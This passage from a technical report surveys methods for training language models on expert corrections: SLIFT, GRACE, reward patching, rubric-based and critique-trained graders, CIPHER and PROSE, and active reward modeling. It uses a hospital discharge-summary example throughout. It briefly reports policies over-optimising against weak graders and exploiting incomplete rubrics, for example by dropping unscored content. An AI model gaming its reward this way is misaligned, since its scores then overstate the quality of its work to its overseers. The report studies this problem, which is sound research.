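An expert's comment may ask for several changes with different scopes. For example, the cardiologist might write that the summary omits the new blood thinner, that the medicines should be in a table, and that the patient's employer needs a letter. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIFT, a method that splits each comment into components and labels each one separately. The labels are based on V, the set of all fully valid answers to the original task, and V_c, the subset that also satisfies component c.

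| Label | Condition | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | V_c = V, so every valid answer satisfies it | Include the new blood thinner | Changes the default behaviour |
| Spec | V_c contains some of V but not all of it | Put the medicines in a table | Teaches an optional refinement |
| Null | Vague, irrelevant, contrary to the task, or a separate request | Write to the employer | None |

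Deleting the diet advice would normally be a Spec, because a summary can be valid with or without it. If the hospital's instructions forbade diet advice, the deletion would be a Fix. Under the labelling prompt, a user's request for a change does not count as evidence that the task required it.

But the label doesn't fully determine how widely a correction should apply. A Fix is necessary for one task, and SLIFT relies on the network to apply it to the right future tasks. Suppose the ward halved a dose, but the record given to the tool doesn't show the change. If the labeller calls that correction a Fix, training might teach the tool to guess low doses.

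Fixes train an adapter called the Generalist. At each token of the original answer, the method compares three probability distributions for the next token: G from the Generalist, H from the frozen original model with the Fixes in its prompt, and B from the frozen model without them. The loss is

loss = average over tokens of [KL(G ‖ H) + 0.5 · KL(G ‖ B)]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The H term pulls the Generalist towards what the model would write if it had seen the Fixes, and the B term holds it near its old behaviour. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the frozen model gives the right one a probability of 90% with the Fixes and 30% without. The loss is lowest when the Generalist gives it about 77%.

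The Specs provide the training signal for a second adapter, the Specialist. After the Generalist writes an answer, the frozen model checks whether any Spec suits the task but has not been applied in the answer. If there is none, the training target is "KEEP". Otherwise, it is "APPLY" followed by a short instruction. The Specialist has to learn to produce this target from the task and the answer alone. In use, the Generalist writes a draft, the Specialist outputs KEEP or APPLY, and after an APPLY the Generalist revises the draft once. For the diet advice, the Specialist would ideally learn to output the deletion instruction only when the record mentions a dietitian.

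Li and colleagues trained two models on MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user, and separately on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real users' chats with ChatGPT. The table gives average scores on MemoryBench's held-out tasks and IFEval scores for the models trained on real feedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

| Version | MemoryBench, Qwen3-8B | MemoryBench, Ministral3-14B | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral3-14B |
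|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 | 82.6 | 65.9 |
| DPO on whole revised answers | 47.8 | 48.4 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 | 86.4 | 69.7 |
| Specs discarded | 51.9 | 51.4 | 84.4 | 67.3 |
| Fixes and Specs in one adapter | 52.3 | 51.1 | 82.9 | 67.6 |
| Labels assigned without seeing the task | 51.1 | 50.7 | 83.0 | 67.3 |
| No KEEP examples | 51.2 | 50.9 | 72.2 | 57.6 |

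The last row shows over-generalisation most clearly. Without examples of leaving an answer alone, the Specialist interfered so often that both models followed instructions worse than before any training. The hospital's 280 opened but unchanged drafts could serve as such examples, if the specialists really read them.

The evidence for separating Fixes from Specs is also good, since the full method beat the single adapter in all four columns. It is less clear that including Specs in the default behaviour does more harm than discarding them, because the single adapter did better than discarding Specs in two columns and worse in the other two. The gains were smaller on new conversations like those in the real-user training data, where SLIFT improved the models' win rate against the original ChatGPT answers by only 1.4 and 1.1 percentage points.

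The frozen model produced all the labels, and another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, checked a sample. It agreed with 88% to 93% of the labels on simulated feedback, depending on the label, and with 83% to 85% on real feedback. Of 500 real components labelled as Fixes, it classed 44 as Specs, so perhaps 9% of what went into the default behaviour should have stayed optional. It also rated 97% of the simulated feedback as fully usable, but only 50% of the real feedback. Li and colleagues report no human check of the labels, and their real users were members of the public, so the results don't show how well a model would label a cardiologist's comments.

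### Storing corrections outside the weights

C3PO and SLIFT both change a model's weights through training, so a team can't set the scope of a correction directly. An older approach leaves the original weights unchanged and stores each correction with an explicit radius. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) adds such a store to one layer of a language model. Each layer turns its input into a vector, and for every input the model gets wrong, GRACE saves this vector as a key, with a replacement output for the layer and a radius. If a later input's vector falls within the radius of its nearest key, GRACE substitutes the saved output. Otherwise the model runs as before.

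Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to make 1,000 corrections in a row to a small question-answering model. Afterwards the model scored 0.96 on the corrected questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72. Ordinary fine-tuning on each error in turn gave 0.82 and 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 keys, because a correction near an existing key with the same answer widens that key's radius instead of adding a new key. But when they replaced 1,392 false sentences in machine-written biographies, it needed 1,341 keys, since hardly any two corrections had the same text. Corrected discharge summaries are just as varied, so the hospital should expect about one key per correction. The right answers in these tests came from existing datasets and Wikipedia rather than from experts.

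### Patching the reward

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to reward models. Their reward model learns from demonstrations by simulated robots and gives each state of the robot a reward between 0 and 1. A search looks for states that earn a high reward but break some rule, and each confirmed case becomes a patch that lowers the reward nearby. In the simplest case, with a single network, the patched reward is

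patched reward = original reward − λ · min(1, Σ strength · exp(−distance² / (2 · width²)))

with any result below zero raised to zero. The sum runs over all the patches. Each one is a Gaussian bump centred on a corrected state, and distance means distance from that centre in the reward model's internal vectors.

A patch's strength and width depend on the violation's severity, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of their settings, the strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × severity and the width starts at 0.2 + 2.3 × severity. Suppose the hospital had a reward model of this kind, with λ = 1, and gave the unwanted diet advice a severity of 0.2. The patch would have a strength of 0.6 and a starting width of 0.66. If the cardiologist's draft originally scored 0.9, it would now score 0.3.

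Before accepting a patch, the software checks it against protected examples and rejects it if it lowers the reward of any of them. Suppose the nearest protected example is a summary at a distance of 1.5 that rightly gives diet advice to a patient without a dietitian. The method treats a patch's effect as zero beyond 3.72 times the patch's width. At a width of 0.66, the patch reaches 2.46 and lowers the summary's reward by 0.05, so it fails. The software then narrows the patch until it passes, at a width of 0.40 and a reach of 1.49.

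| Distance from the corrected draft | Original reward | Patched, width 0.66 | Patched, width 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 (protected summary) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

If the protected summary were only 0.6 away, the width would have to fall to 0.16, which is below the setting's minimum of 0.2, so the software would reject the patch. This could easily happen, because two patients' records may differ only in a line about a dietitian, and the reward model may place their summaries close together. A patch can also only lower a reward, so it suits deletions better than additions. For example, it can penalise drafts that omit an allergy but can't reward those that mention it.

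Malomgré and Simoens tested patching in five simulated movement tasks, where the policy also received the task's own reward. Patches lowered the reward for states outside the range of the demonstrations. The average result was better with patches in four of the tasks, though one gain was tiny (from 3,540 to 3,544). The largest gain was on a four-legged robot called Ant, from 3,974 to 4,816. However, these results are for the best version of the patches on each task. In a separate comparison on Ant, all five strictness settings scored slightly below the unpatched model, while a version with more tolerance around the demonstrations reached 5,086, so the benefit evidently depends on tuning.

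Malomgré and Simoens also tried rules that the demonstrations didn't contain. When eight simulated robots shared a corridor, patches for keeping their distance cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. On a version of Ant where breaking the rules helped the robot move forward, patches reduced the share of time in violation only from 88.4% to 80.2%, although the robot did its task better. Checking the rules at every step cut violations to 1.9%, but the robot barely moved. These Ant runs covered only about half of the planned training. Malomgré and Simoens used programs for all the checking in these experiments and leave human review to future work.

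### Forgetting, accumulation and conflict

A model trained on corrections doesn't grow as they accumulate, but training on new ones can erase what it learned from old ones. The team also can't easily remove a single correction from the weights. Separate adapters might help. Stephan and colleagues trained one for each piece of feedback and found that a model using the sum of two adapters followed both pieces about as well as it followed each piece with that piece's adapter alone. They tested only ten pairs, which is little evidence about summing 120 adapters.

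A store of local corrections leaves the original model unchanged, and the team can delete any entry. But each entry fixes one thing without updating related answers. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, correcting a model's answer about the latest pandemic from swine flu to COVID doesn't change its answer about the previous pandemic. Likewise, a stored correction to a dose wouldn't change the monitoring advice that depends on that dose.

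Local stores also cover less than one would expect from their size. In one of Malomgré and Simoens' tests, 1,063 patches noticeably lowered the reward for only 21% of the rule-breaking states in the demonstrations. Badly placed patches can also make the policy much worse. On a swimming task, one version limited to 1,000 patches cut the policy's score from 342 to 36 because it removed reward from too many states close to the demonstrations.

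Suppose the cardiologist deletes diet advice from one summary and adds it to a similar one a week later. GRACE handles this conflict by shrinking the radius of both corrections until they no longer overlap. If the older key has a radius of 1.0 and the new one lies 0.8 away, each ends up with a radius of 0.4. Forgetting can therefore occur in a local store too, because an input 0.9 from the older key, on the side opposite the new one, loses its correction even though nobody objected to it there.

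Two reward patches could cancel each other out. If one lowered the reward for including the advice and the other lowered the reward for omitting it by the same amount, the reward model's preference between the two summaries would be the same as before the patches. If the team had protected the first corrected summary, the software might narrow or reject the later patch, so the outcome would depend on the order of the corrections.

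SLIFT labels each comment against its own task and never compares comments across tasks, so contradictory Fixes would train the Generalist in opposite directions. Contradictory Specs are less of a problem if the records show how the cases differ, because the Specialist can then learn that one patient has a dietitian and the other doesn't. If the records don't show the difference, or if two experts disagree, none of these methods can determine the right scope, and somebody has to ask the cardiologist why she deleted the sentence.

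## Learning from the expert's written explanations

If the cardiologist had typed "he already sees a dietitian" when she deleted the diet advice, nobody would have to ask her why, because only one of the three explanations fits that comment. With edits alone, the team needed two more of her drafts to become 85% confident of that explanation. A model that has learned the reason from her comment can also flag a summary that refers a patient to a smoking clinic he already attends, even if no specialist has ever corrected that mistake.

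The team would learn less from a score. If she had rated the draft 60 out of 100, they wouldn't know whether she took off the 40 points for the diet advice, a wrong dose or the layout.

Even so, the usual way to train a language model to judge pairs of outputs ignores any written reasons a person gave for their choice. As *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, the model writes out its reasoning, names a winner and earns a reward if it chose correctly. Every word of the model's reasoning gets the same credit, whether it identified the decisive fault or was padding.

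A team can put the expert's explanations in the prompt of a grader, a language model that critiques and scores outputs. It can also fine-tune the grader to write critiques like the expert's, or store the explanations and look up the relevant ones when a similar case comes up.

### An experiment with a stand-in expert

Ye and Benton compared prompting with fine-tuning on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from two research fellowship programmes.

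The stand-in expert was Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each output, considered what score the critique justified, and then scored the output from 0 to 100. The grader was the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

Ye and Benton measured success by the share of the performance gap that each method recovered:

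share recovered = (expert's score after training − score before) / (highest achievable score − score before)

To find the highest achievable score, they trained the policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised story scores by 39 points and plan scores by 18. They stopped training by hand when the policy's outputs became too alike, so the size of the gap depends partly on their judgement.

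The baseline grader received the same instructions as the expert but no examples of the expert's work. Training against this grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Both figures come from the last checkpoint before the expert's scores began to fall.

### Explanations in the grader's prompt

In each round of the prompting method, the current policy writes a batch of outputs, and the expert critiques some of them. A strong language model then reads ten outputs, along with the expert's critiques and the grader's own, and writes a rubric meant to bring the grader's judgments closer to the expert's. For the stories, the software repeated this 20 times and kept the three rubrics that produced the closest match to the expert's grades on 800 other outputs. The policy trained against these rubrics in blocks of 50 steps, and the expert graded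 100 new outputs after each block. If the expert's average grade fell by a standard deviation or more, a new round began.

To measure agreement, Ye and Benton compared advantages. An output's advantage is its score minus the average score of all the outputs for the same prompt. Reinforcement learning makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If the change in probability is proportional to the grader's advantage, then for a small training step

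change in expert's average score ≈ η · average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

where η is the size of the step. Suppose the grader gives three summaries of one patient's stay advantages of +10, 0 and −10. If the expert scores them 70, 60 and 50, the average product is about 67, and training should help. If the expert's scores are the other way round, it is about −67, and training should do harm.

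In practice the forecast was too optimistic, mostly predicting improvement even while the expert's scores were falling. This may be because some failures, such as incoherent or overlong outputs, appeared suddenly. Agreement was still useful for choosing between similar graders, but measuring it properly took about 1,000 expert grades.

On stories, the policy trained with rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert grades, 50 times fewer than direct training. Updating the rubric more than once hardly helped. On plans, the policy recovered about 35% of the gap with 30 times fewer grades than direct training, but the unaided grader had already reached 39%, so the expert's explanations added nothing. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may need such guidance less.

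Examples did worse than rubrics. When the prompt contained five of the expert's complete critiques, the policy over-optimised sooner. Giving the grader two critiques of earlier stories on the same topic worked better and recovered about 35% of the gap, but it required about 5,000 expert grades and did not help with the plans.

Although each rubric drew on only ten critiques, most of the expert's work went into choosing between rubrics and checking for over-optimisation. The hospital could easily write a rubric from ten of its specialists' comments, but it couldn't have them do 800 more reviews to find out whether the rubric was good.

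Ye and Benton also tested whether it matters which outputs the expert critiques. From a pool of about 100, they picked outputs at random, outputs whose ten scores from the grader varied most relative to their average, or outputs on which the grader and expert disagreed most. Neither of the last two methods produced better agreement between grader and expert than random choice. Two prompts written from the same critiques differed more in agreement than the selection methods did on average. This result concerns prompts built from a handful of critiques, so careful selection might still help when fine-tuning on thousands.

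### Rubrics drawn from experts' comments

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to comments that experts write in the margins of documents. It asks a language model to infer what prompts an expert to comment and why she makes that comment rather than another. The model must identify specific, local patterns rather than general qualities such as completeness. For the hospital, "recommends a referral that the record shows has already happened" would be specific enough, but "accuracy" would be too vague.

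According to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a good rubric reflects expert knowledge, covers every important aspect of quality, gives more weight to facts than to style, and consists of items that a judge can check one at a time without outside information. The last requirement is hard to meet in a hospital, because a judge can't check a dose without the medication chart, so the chart would have to be part of what the judge reads.

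Coverage is a bigger problem when the rubric comes from corrections, because experts comment on faults and not on what the drafts already do well. If every draft names the follow-up clinic, no specialist will ask for it and the rubric won't include it. A policy trained only on the rubric could drop the clinic without lowering its score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, warns that policies may exploit incomplete rubrics in this way, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean better work. A team can reduce the risk by asking a specialist to add requirements she takes for granted.

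### Training the grader to write the critiques

Fine-tuning recovered much more of the gap. Ye and Benton trained the grader to reproduce the expert's whole judgement, from critique to score, and updated it at fixed intervals with critiques of the policy's latest outputs.

| Task and setting | Expert grades at the start | Training steps between updates | New grades per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
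| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took about 3 times fewer expert grades than direct training, and 80% recovery took up to 20 times fewer. For plans, full recovery took 10 times fewer. Ye and Benton report that the exact interval between updates made little difference within a reasonable range.

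The updates themselves did matter. In a separate test, they trained a fresh policy against the grader from each round. Graders from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first-round grader, which had been trained only on the untrained policy's stories, didn't. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on ordinary stories, but the later ones were better at judging the unusual stories that a policy writes after hundreds of steps of training to maximize its score.

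To see what the written critiques contributed, Ye and Benton trained another grader on the scores alone, with as much data as in the heavy setting. The policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. They also showed the grader the expert's critique without the score, had it write its own judgement, and then trained it to produce that judgement without seeing the critique. This worked as well as training on critiques and scores together, which suggests that the critiques contained nearly all the useful information.

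However, the grader trained on scores also had an extra layer that output a number directly, so it no longer reasoned in writing before it scored. Part of its weakness may come from losing that step rather than from losing the expert's explanations. A fairer comparison would use a grader that still reasons in writing but learns only from scores.

The stand-in expert probably also makes explanations look more valuable than they would be with human experts. It was prompted to write the critique first and base the score on it, so the critique helped determine the score. A cardiologist usually makes the edit first and explains it afterwards, if at all. The same model, Claude Opus, also judged the final results, so a policy that recovered the whole gap had learned to write what Claude Opus scores highly, which may not be the same as writing well. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice,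 although they consider the differences between methods large compared with the variation between runs.

Even the smallest setting requires 3,000 grades at the start, each with a long critique. At 50 drafts a week, the hospital's specialists would need more than a year to supply them. Stopping early could leave the grader worse than if it had never been trained, because fine-tuning on a small number of critiques at first reduced the story grader's agreement with the expert. A team with 120 comments should therefore probably start with a rubric or a store of explanations.

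### Models trained on human feedback

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a feedback model on human comments. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two companies. Each annotator wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful a response was, and other annotators revised some of the responses to follow that feedback. This produced 14,461 revised responses and feedback on 81,642 responses.

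Few of these annotators were experts in the sense used in this report. Those who worked on science and coding questions needed a relevant qualification, such as a degree or experience as a software engineer. The paper describes no such requirement for general questions, which account for 46% of the responses with feedback. Three to five people commented on each response, and the researchers kept the comments from the three whose overall ratings agreed best, which a hospital with one specialist per department can't do.

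In the finished system, one model writes a draft, the feedback model comments on it, and an edit model revises it. At first, the edit model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect the cause was the imitation loss, which stays low when the model copies the draft because most words don't change in a revision. They fixed the problem by training a reward model to score good revisions above both copies and revisions that didn't address the feedback, then using it to train the edit model further.

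On Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions where a language model judges the answers, feedback and revision raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8. A stronger model from Nvidia rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, with overlapping confidence intervals. The Nvidia model reached 91.0 when the system wrote eight drafts per question and used many more comments, compared with 88.5 for simply picking the best of 16 drafts. In a test on 44 questions, human annotators preferred the full system's answer 16 times and the original model's 7 times, and saw little difference 21 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

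The comments seem to matter most on hard questions. On Arena Hard, an edit model trained with them scored 86.4, and one trained without them scored 84.5. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the model trained without comments did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. About a third of the comments the edit model received gave it nothing to act on, because they described a response without suggesting any improvement.

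### Rewarding a critique for its reasons

A feedback model can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If it only has to say which of two answers is better, it will be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with the ones people had written for the same pairs in HelpSteer3, and counted a critique as flawed if it had too little in common with the human one. When the models picked the right answer, their critiques were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter judge. Some of the critiques counted as flawed may have made sound points that the annotators didn't.

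Their remedy is to reward the model for matching the human reasons as well as the verdict. A language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap with F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model makes most of the human's points and few others. The reward is

- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 if the verdict is right, and
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the overlap is above 0.5,

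where λ is at most 1. Suppose the cardiologist prefers one summary to another because it gets the dose right. A grader that chooses the same summary for its clear headings earns 1, and one that mentions the dose earns 1 + λ. A good critique attached to the wrong verdict earns nothing. When the researchers rewarded those critiques too, accuracy fell.

Most of their 164,000 training pairs had no human critique, as is usual with expert corrections. Giving the bonus only where a critique existed made the model worse than ignoring the critiques, probably because pairs with and without critiques were then rewarded by different rules. So they trained another model on the pairs with critiques to predict the reward, and used its predictions for the rest. They had to keep training this predictor alongside the grader, because its accuracy declined as the grader's critiques changed.

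With this method, a 7-billion-parameter grader scored higher on all seven benchmarks than the same grader trained on verdicts alone, averaging 63.4% against 61.6%. (The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, but the seven scores it reports average 63.4%.) A policy trained against the new grader won 52% of comparisons with one trained against the verdict-only grader and lost 39%, though language models judged all of them. The human critiques came from the HelpSteer3 annotators, so neither study shows what a model could learn from a cardiologist's comments.

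### Storing explanations and reusing them

A team with too few explanations for fine-tuning can leave the model unchanged and store them in a database. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, CIPHER, in 2024. It infers a reason from each edit instead of asking the user for one.

For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar past documents, usually five, by comparing vectors that represent their content. A language model merges the preferences stored with them into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and the policy writes its draft with that description in the prompt. If the user then changes the draft substantially, the language model writes an explanation of the edit, and CIPHER stores it with the document. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used, because a language model asked to explain so small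 an edit would wrongly infer that the user has no preferences.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds on their summary and email tasks, with GPT-4 as both policy and user. The table gives the total edit distance, in tokens, for the best version of each method.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
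| Similar past edits in the prompt, without explanations | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The user's true preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. On emails, showing the policy past edits hardly helped until the reason for them was put into words. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every document made summaries worse than no learning at all, because the simulated user wanted different things from different kinds of document. This is the problem of scope again, and retrieving descriptions from similar documents solves it only if those documents call for similar treatment.

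Still, CIPHER's explanations were often wrong. For summaries, the descriptions from the version that needed the least editing matched the right kind of document 48% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Three people also edited some of its summaries and left 60% unchanged, compared with 77% of those written from the true preferences. The researchers had told these editors which preferences to apply, so this didn't test whether CIPHER can discover what a person wants.

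*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) presents PROSE, a method meant to make the explanations more accurate. PROSE learns from users' own writing. It writes a description of the user's preferences, produces a text from that description, compares the text with the user's, and revises the description until the two texts match or it reaches a set number of attempts. It then splits the description into parts, much as SLIFT splits comments, and checks each part against the user's earlier texts. A language model rates each match from −2 (clearly contradicts) to +2 (clearly confirms), and PROSE drops any part whose average rating is too low.

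The hospital could use that check on its own rules. Suppose the model has inferred "never give diet advice" from the cardiologist's deletion. Under that rule, three of her earlier summaries get ratings of +1, −2 and −2, with the two low ratings going to summaries that contain diet advice. The average is −1, so the hospital would discard the rule.

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33% in tests where GPT-4o played the user. Adding the user's past texts to the prompt as examples increased the lead to 47%, but this combination was at most 9% better than the examples alone. So most of that lead must have come from the examples, and the main advantage of a written description may be that the user can read and correct it.

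Newer systems also learn from what happens when they reuse a stored explanation. *Promptile* (2026), which suggests fragments of past prompts, records whether the user accepts, rejects or rewrites each one. It keeps the rewritten version for similar cases and lowers the priority of fragments that users often reject. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) starts from human experts' comments on a model's wrong legal judgements. A language model turns each comment into a general rule and a corrected example, and the system adds the rule only after checking it for conflicts with existing rules.

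### Real people are harder to learn from

*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested simplified versions of these methods on simulated and real users, who had to make summaries suitable for an audience such as young children or busy managers. One method put the last five edits in the prompt, and the other kept a running list of inferred preferences. With GPT-4o as the user, both methods reduced editing after a single example and then stopped improving.

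In a test with 30 real people, putting past edits in the prompt brought no significant improvement. The list of preferences did, but only eight people used that version, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou don't trust this result and conclude that neither method helped. Their evidence is also limited, because they excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished and left out the search for similar documents, which is central to CIPHER.

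The problem was that the inferred explanations left out important details. In one case, the model correctly inferred that the user had shortened the summary significantly, but its explanation included neither the old length nor the new one, so later summaries stayed as long as before. The explanations also rarely suggested why the user had removed one part rather than another. Simulated users' preferences are easier to infer because their edits are more extreme and more consistent. GPT-4o's versions for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's.

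### Can the team trust the stated reason?

Asking the expert for her reason avoids this guesswork, but the reason she writes may not be why she made the edit. The cardiologist might delete the diet advice because the summary is too long, then type "already sees a dietitian" because it sounds more medical. A grader trained on that comment would learn a rule she doesn't follow. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues note that users may not be fully aware of their own preferences.

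Some written reasons are worthless. *BriefMe* (2025), a test of language models on legal briefs, required raters to justify their scores. Some justifications were generic or irrelevant, and the researchers suspected that raters might be using AI tools to write them. Edits can also fail to match the written reasons when different people supply the two. In the early stages of HelpSteer3, annotators often ignored the feedback they were supposed to follow and changed whatever they thought needed changing.

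An expert's stated reason for an edit can be useful even if it isn't the true cause, as long as it helps the model predict what the expert will want next time. The best evidence from real people that reasons can do this comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues, who found that rewarding a grader for matching people's stated reasons improved its verdicts on all seven benchmarks. But the average gain was less than two percentage points, and the study used ordinary annotators' views of general answers.

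The hospital could run its own test by giving one grader the first 80 corrections with the specialists' comments and a second grader the same corrections without them. A third grader should get the comments attached to the wrong corrections, because extra medical text might help a grader even when it doesn't explain the correction. Each grader would then choose between the draft and the corrected version for the other 40. With only 40 pairs, the team could detect a large difference but not a small one. If the grader with the correctly matched comments isn't clearly more accurate than the one with the shuffled comments, the team has no good reason to trust the explanations over the edits.

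## Choosing what experts review and how they are asked

The hospital's tool writes about 500 summaries a week, and the specialists open about 50 of them, mostly whichever they happen to notice. The team could let software choose the 50 instead. This is active learning, in which a model helps to pick the examples that people label next. It runs as a loop:

1. Train the reward model on the feedback collected so far.
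2. Gather a pool of outputs that nobody has reviewed.
3. Score each one with an acquisition rule, a formula that estimates how much the expert's response would teach the model.
4. Send the batch with the highest scores to the experts.
5. Add their responses to the training data and return to step 1.

### Uncertainty and disagreement

The simplest acquisition rule picks the draft whose fate is hardest to predict. If p is the predicted probability that the specialist will approve a draft unchanged, the uncertainty is the entropy

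H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 100%.

A prediction can be uncertain because the model has seen too few similar cases, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. A review would help then. A prediction can also be uncertain because the specialist is inconsistent, perhaps because she trims wordy paragraphs only when she has time. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and one more review would improve the model very little.

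To tell them apart, a team can train an ensemble: several reward models that start from different random weights or see different samples of the corrections. If the models disagree about a draft, the data haven't settled the question. The team can measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the predictions, or by the expected information gain:

gain = H(average p) − average of H(p)

Expected information gain is the number of bits that the specialist's verdict should reveal, on average, about which model is right. Suppose three reward models predict the chance that a specialist will approve each of four summaries.

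| Summary | Three predictions | Average | Entropy (bits) | Standard deviation | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a routine stay | 95%, 93%, 97% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| B: accurate but wordy | 50%, 52%, 48% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| C: a child's dose, based on weight | 95%, 80%, 20% | 65% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| D: an outdated medication list | 20%, 30%, 25% | 25% | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.006 |

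Entropy is highest for B, although all three models agree that approval has an even chance. Both measures of disagreement are highest for C, where the specialist's verdict would show which model to trust.

A third option, for a team that wants corrections, is to pick the draft most likely to need one, which is D, with a 75% chance. This produces more preference pairs per hour of review, but most of them will concern errors that the models can already recognise.

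### Information gain across a batch

These rules score each draft separately, so a batch of ten could contain the same problem ten times. One remedy is to cluster similar drafts and take at most one from each cluster. Another is D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics that scores the batch as a whole.

D-optimal design suits the kind of reward model that the hospital might use, with a trainable head on a frozen network. The aim is to pin down the head's weights. For each pair of outputs that an expert might compare, let d be the difference between their lists of features, and let p be the predicted probability that the first output wins. The batch then has the Fisher information

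I = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

where d dᵀ is a square table of the products of d's entries. The rule picks the batch that gives this table the largest determinant, which roughly means the smallest region of plausible weights. A "past-aware" version first adds the information from earlier comparisons.

Suppose the model has two features, the accuracy of the medication list and the completeness of the follow-up plan, each with a weight of 1. Earlier comparisons supplied 1.2 units of information about the first weight and 1.0 about the second. The other entries in the table are zero, so its determinant is 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2.

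| Possible comparison | d | p | Information added | New determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: medication lists differ | (2, 0) | 88% | 0.42 on medication | 1.62 |
| Q: follow-up plans differ | (0, 2) | 88% | 0.42 on follow-up | 1.70 |
| R: one follow-up plan is far better | (0, 5) | 99% | 0.17 on follow-up | 1.40 |

Q ranks first because the model is less certain about follow-up plans. R has a larger difference but adds less because its answer is easy to guess. For a batch of two, P and Q give 2.30, while Q and another comparison just like it give 2.21. The rule therefore favors varied questions without a separate clustering step.

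This formula doesn't fit corrections neatly, because the team can't calculate d until the specialist has written the second text. The team could instead apply the formula to a model that predicts approval from a single draft, using that draft's features in place of d.

### Active reward modeling

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, applied D-optimal design to the last layer of a neural reward model and called this active reward modeling. They compared eight selection methods, including entropy, the largest difference in predicted score, and BatchBALD, which extends the information gain above to whole batches. Another was coreset selection, which looks for a small set of examples that would train nearly the same model as the full pool.

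Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's public collections on helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the software drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, and each method chose between 125 and 1,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs. An existing reward model simulated the annotators by supplying the labels.

Both versions of D-optimal design beat the other methods at ranking new responses and at finding the best of 500, and their results varied less between runs. Shen and colleagues show the advantage as learning curves but don't give a single figure for the labels saved. D-optimal design also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on top of fixed features. Comparing responses to different prompts helped every method, and it helped the entropy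 method most.

Even the smallest batch, 125 labels, was larger than the hospital's whole collection of 120 corrections. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) also question whether D-optimal design is the right goal for preference data, and report better efficiency with rules designed for such data.

### Why random choice is hard to beat

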